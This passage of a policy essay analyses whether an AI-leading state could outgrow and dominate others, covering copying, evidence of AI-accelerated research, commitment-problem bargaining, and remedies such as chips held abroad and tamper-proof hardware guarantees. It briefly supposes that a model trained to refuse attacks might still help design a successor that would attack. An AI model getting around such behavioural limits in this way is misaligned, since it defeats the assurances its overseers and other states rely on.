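Pooling narrows the gap without closing it. By *t* = 9, the leader is 3.5 times the size of the pooled bloc, and ten times the four members' combined size if they stayed separate. With ordinary growth of 10% per period, the leader would still be 1.25 times the size of the bloc, whether the members pooled or not. Because growth accelerates, waiting until *t* = 5 to pool would leave the members with a combined size of only 1.4 at *t* = 9, about half of what they would have reached by pooling at the start. Full pooling is a demanding assumption, since the members would have to invest as one economy, which goes far beyond sharing a data centre. The formula also gives the leader infinite output at *t* = 10, so at best it describes growth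 for a limited time.

The result reverses if the bloc starts larger than the leader. With two more members of 0.2 each, it would start at 1.2 and reach 30 by *t* = 8, when the leader would be at 5. This is why Davidson thinks a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, provided the others trade freely among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter. He points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. But Britain started from a tiny share and never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, so its rise is weak evidence that any country could pass half.

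The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, so Davidson thinks the most likely case is an American-led coalition that outgrows authoritarian states by extending today's controls on chip exports. Many middle powers would belong to this coalition at first, but they might later be left behind too. He imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could stop this. Allies of the United States would want the binding commitments, because the United States would start with a little under half of the coalition's output and would need few partners to leave the rest behind.

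### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection to his own argument, that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their models on the answers of the leader's models. Trade would also spread the technology, because American AI would be most valuable in combination with factories and workers, and most of those are in other countries. If an American model helped a German factory build better robots, those robots would be in Germany. American companies would compete to make such sales unless their government forbade them. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

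Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario AI 2027, replied that copying would still happen at human speed. Engineers need months to take apart, understand and copy a foreign product. If the leader's technology were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, a six-month delay would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it. He also expects spying to become much harder, because AI systems would do the secret research and few people would know enough to leak it.

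Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which would speed up their copying. Kokotajlo doubts that AI six months behind would be good enough by then, and expects the leader to use those months to hold its rivals back. Davidson accepts that copying might be too slow while software is improving explosively. But he expects that phase to end, after which followers would get equally good AI while the leader was still building factories and robots. Kokotajlo thinks the two phases would overlap.

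Much therefore depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson estimates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would need about nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. At one doubling a year, his estimate for the period soon after AI matches human workers, this would take nine years and leave a bloc plenty of time to respond. It would take only nine months at one doubling a month, a rate he has since said is more plausible than he first thought.

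The two also disagree about ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Davidson thinks ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could hire away ASML's staff and buy directly from its suppliers. Davidson replies that this would take many months, which seems right for a machine this complicated. A chokepoint protects a bloc if the leader needs longer to get around it than its lead will last.

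Sam Winter-Levy objected that even a country with a huge economy cannot dominate a state with nuclear weapons. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US cannot dictate to either country. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. The objection applies much more to France and Britain, which have their own nuclear weapons, than to Canada or Japan.

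### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Most of this argument depends on AI making AI research faster. Economists have tried to work out when such a process would keep accelerating by itself. In a model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each improvement in algorithms affects the next in two ways. It makes further research harder or easier, depending on how many good ideas are left, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI can do more of the research. The model measures these effects as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without more staff or computing power if

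*a* + *bc* > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of research, *b* is their effect on AI capability, and *c* is the effect of that capability on the pace of research. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Even full automation would not guarantee this, since ideas may get harder to find or experiments may have to wait for chips.

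Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Even at 9%, if the gains compound, the 8 points by which open models trail the best closed ones would double research productivity, since 1.09⁸ is about 2. A bloc that relied on open models would then get half as much research as the leader from the same staff and chips, or a third as much at 15% per point.

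Newer evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, then spent 11 weeks examining confidential data at the company. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (5 November 2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025.

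METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic's models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI had not helped. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. It also said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

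Anthropic's position has also changed. In its share-offering filing, published that same week, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and was giving her own view. The threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so an estimate of 1.9 does not settle whether the company has crossed it.

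METR's finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because research can become twice as fast and stay at that speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this kind of speedup from a self-amplifying process, and adds that research can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. METR studied one company, on tasks that are easy to measure, so its result is weak evidence about factories or national economies. Chinese and European developers can use AI for research too, so the leader's head start in months need not grow, even if the gap in capability does.

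*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that several developers who share improvements can become self-amplifying as a group even if none of them could alone. This gives a bloc a reason to pool its research as well as its chips. But if its members publish their results, the leader can use those results too.

### Bargains that the stronger side can break

A shrinking bloc may be tempted to confront the leader while it still has a chance. James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two governments that know each other's strength exactly and prefer a deal to a war may still fight, because one is growing stronger and cannot commit to honouring the deal later.

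Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 in each of eleven rounds, and a war at any point decides who gets everything from then on. A side with an even chance of winning now can expect 5.5 from fighting at once. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole first round. In the remaining ten rounds, the rival has to give it only what it could expect to win by fighting then, which is 10*q* if its chance of winning has dropped to *q*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 10*q*, which is less than 5.5 if *q* is below 0.45. A fall of just over five percentage points is enough to make immediate war the better choice, even if the rival offers the whole first round.

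The cost of war does not necessarily prevent this. If a war would cost the weaker side the same later as now, its rival can subtract that cost from later offers, and the threshold stays at 0.45. The temptation disappears only if the war would destroy most of what the winner hoped to gain, as a nuclear war would. Middle powers are therefore more likely to face a choice about an embargo or sabotage, and the same reasoning applies to both.

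In the growth example, this reasoning leads a bloc to wait too long. Assume that the pooled bloc's chance of prevailing equals its share of the two sides' combined output, and that it always looks eleven rounds ahead. Its chance starts at 44% and falls so slowly that waiting is better in every early round. Confronting first becomes the better choice at *t* = 8, when the bloc's chance has dropped to 31% and is about to drop to 22%. In that round, confronting is worth 3.4 and waiting 3.2. One round earlier, confronting was worth 3.9 and waiting 4.1.

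A real bloc also needs time to agree. If two periods pass between the first alarm and joint action, the members have to start preparing at *t* = 6, when the leader's output has grown only from 1.25 to 1.6 times the bloc's. Many governments would attribute that to a few good years. If they start at *t* = 8, they act at *t* = 10, when the leader's output in the formula has become infinite. The slow start of the EU's gigafactories suggests that a delay of several years is realistic.

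A bloc that knows it is slow to act may set a very low threshold for action and so risk acting too early. Cunningham and colleagues point out that accelerating growth can be a short spurt that ends when research runs out of chips, data or human judgement. An embargo imposed during such a spurt would damage the members' own economies to stop a lead that was about to level off. Governments will find it hard to tell a spurt from lasting acceleration because much of the evidence is secret. The public version of METR's report leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, and 80,000 Hours notes that METR itself admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Officials in Tokyo and Berlin could therefore read the report and reasonably reach different conclusions.

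### What a leader could do to be believed

A leader also has reason to prevent such a confrontation, because it would rather not be attacked. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. Modest reassurance can be enough, since the weaker side in the eleven-round example keeps the peace if it expects its later chance to be at least 0.45. Other states may also doubt that such an advantage is possible or that it would last.

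Patell and Guest give two reasons ordinary promises fail here. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Intentions can also change, because a new president may want different things and the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks easy. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help either, because a government that secretly planned to dominate others would gladly pay. It has the most to gain from being left alone until it is ready.

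A deposit that the leader loses if it breaks its promise is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in countries it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked another state. Middle powers are natural hosts, and some already have large American data centres. But no leader has yet agreed to keep chips abroad on these terms, and the deposit would have to grow with the leader's economy. In the growth example, chips worth a fifth of the leader's output at the start would be worth 2% of its output at *t* = 9. A leader that strong might also be able to take the chips back by force.

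The United States could start on some weaker measures now. Congress could pass a law requiring it to vote before any first strike, including a non-nuclear one, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. However, a later government could repeal the law, and developers do not know how to make a model reliably refuse to attack. Rivals would also have to check that there was no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that refused to attack anyone might help design a successor that would. Patell and Guest recommend combining several such measures, since none is likely to be enough alone.

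### Guarantees built into chips

The most ambitious idea is to make the chips enforce the promise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about it, and could block a run that broke the rules. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

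*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of promise that the same technology supports. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps one state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping its training runs, making it share its models or giving other states a veto over large new runs. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state get ahead but stops it from building what would threaten others, such as defences that make their nuclear missiles useless. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they give up less under it. Weaker states should be wary of it, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might undermine a nuclear force, and by the time an unlisted one appeared, those states would have lost the strength to object.

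Everyone would also have to trust the hardware. Rival states would need to review the design together, watch the factories and keep a register of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone got 1,000 tampered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. Taking apart three in every thousand would raise that chance to 95%.

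Parts of this system already exist. Some commercial chips can encrypt their work and prove to an outsider which software they are running. In April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though the company had suggested its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues thought the full system could take several years, and Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026, while METR's findings about faster research concern the next year.

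Even perfect devices would leave gaps. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may be unable to find smuggled chips or may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the faster one, and a limit on large training runs would then miss it. A state also could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte and somebody may have kept a copy.

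Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could hold if breaking it gives at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance. In a simplified version, where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1. With a 95% chance of winning, breaking it would be worth about 1.3. The agreement is therefore most likely to hold while no state is far ahead, and a leader that is pulling away has the least reason to sign.

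### Access that nobody can withdraw

A smaller promise would meet the need middle powers felt when Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026. A developer could use the hardware Petrie and colleagues describe to place an encrypted copy of its best model on chips in another country. The host could use the model privately but could not extract it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. The host would need enough chips and electricity of its own to run the model.

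The design's update requirement could undo this. To keep security current, Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip should stop working unless it installs a new software update every few months. Whoever approves the updates could then switch the model off by withholding one. To prevent that, either the right to keep running an agreed model would have to be among the rules that no later update can change, or several states would have to control the updates together.

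A permanent copy also loses value as the leader develops better models. In the growth example, a member that received the leader's best model at *t* = 5 would, by *t* = 9, be using technology from when the leader was one-fifth as large. The promise would therefore have to cover every new model. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that no chip may run a new model until other states have received it, but say this is hard to enforce without a third party that everyone trusts. They think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps in return for a fair price.

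| Remedy | What it needs | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and laws against first strikes | Officials and institutions that other states believe | Yes, but a later government can reverse them |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | Data centres outside the leader's control and a host able to disable them | The data centres do, the agreement does not |
| Models that refuse to attack other states | Reliable control of AI behaviour and a check for secret models | No |
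| Guarantees built into chips | Tamper-proof cases, a trusted processor, supervised factories and a chip register | Only some parts |
| Access that nobody can withdraw | The same hardware, local chips and power, and protected software rules | Yes for open-weight models, no for closed ones |

If a bloc wants more than open-weight models, it could offer chip-making machines, sites and electricity in return. Aarne and Petrie's reasoning suggests that it should do so early, while the leader still needs these resources.
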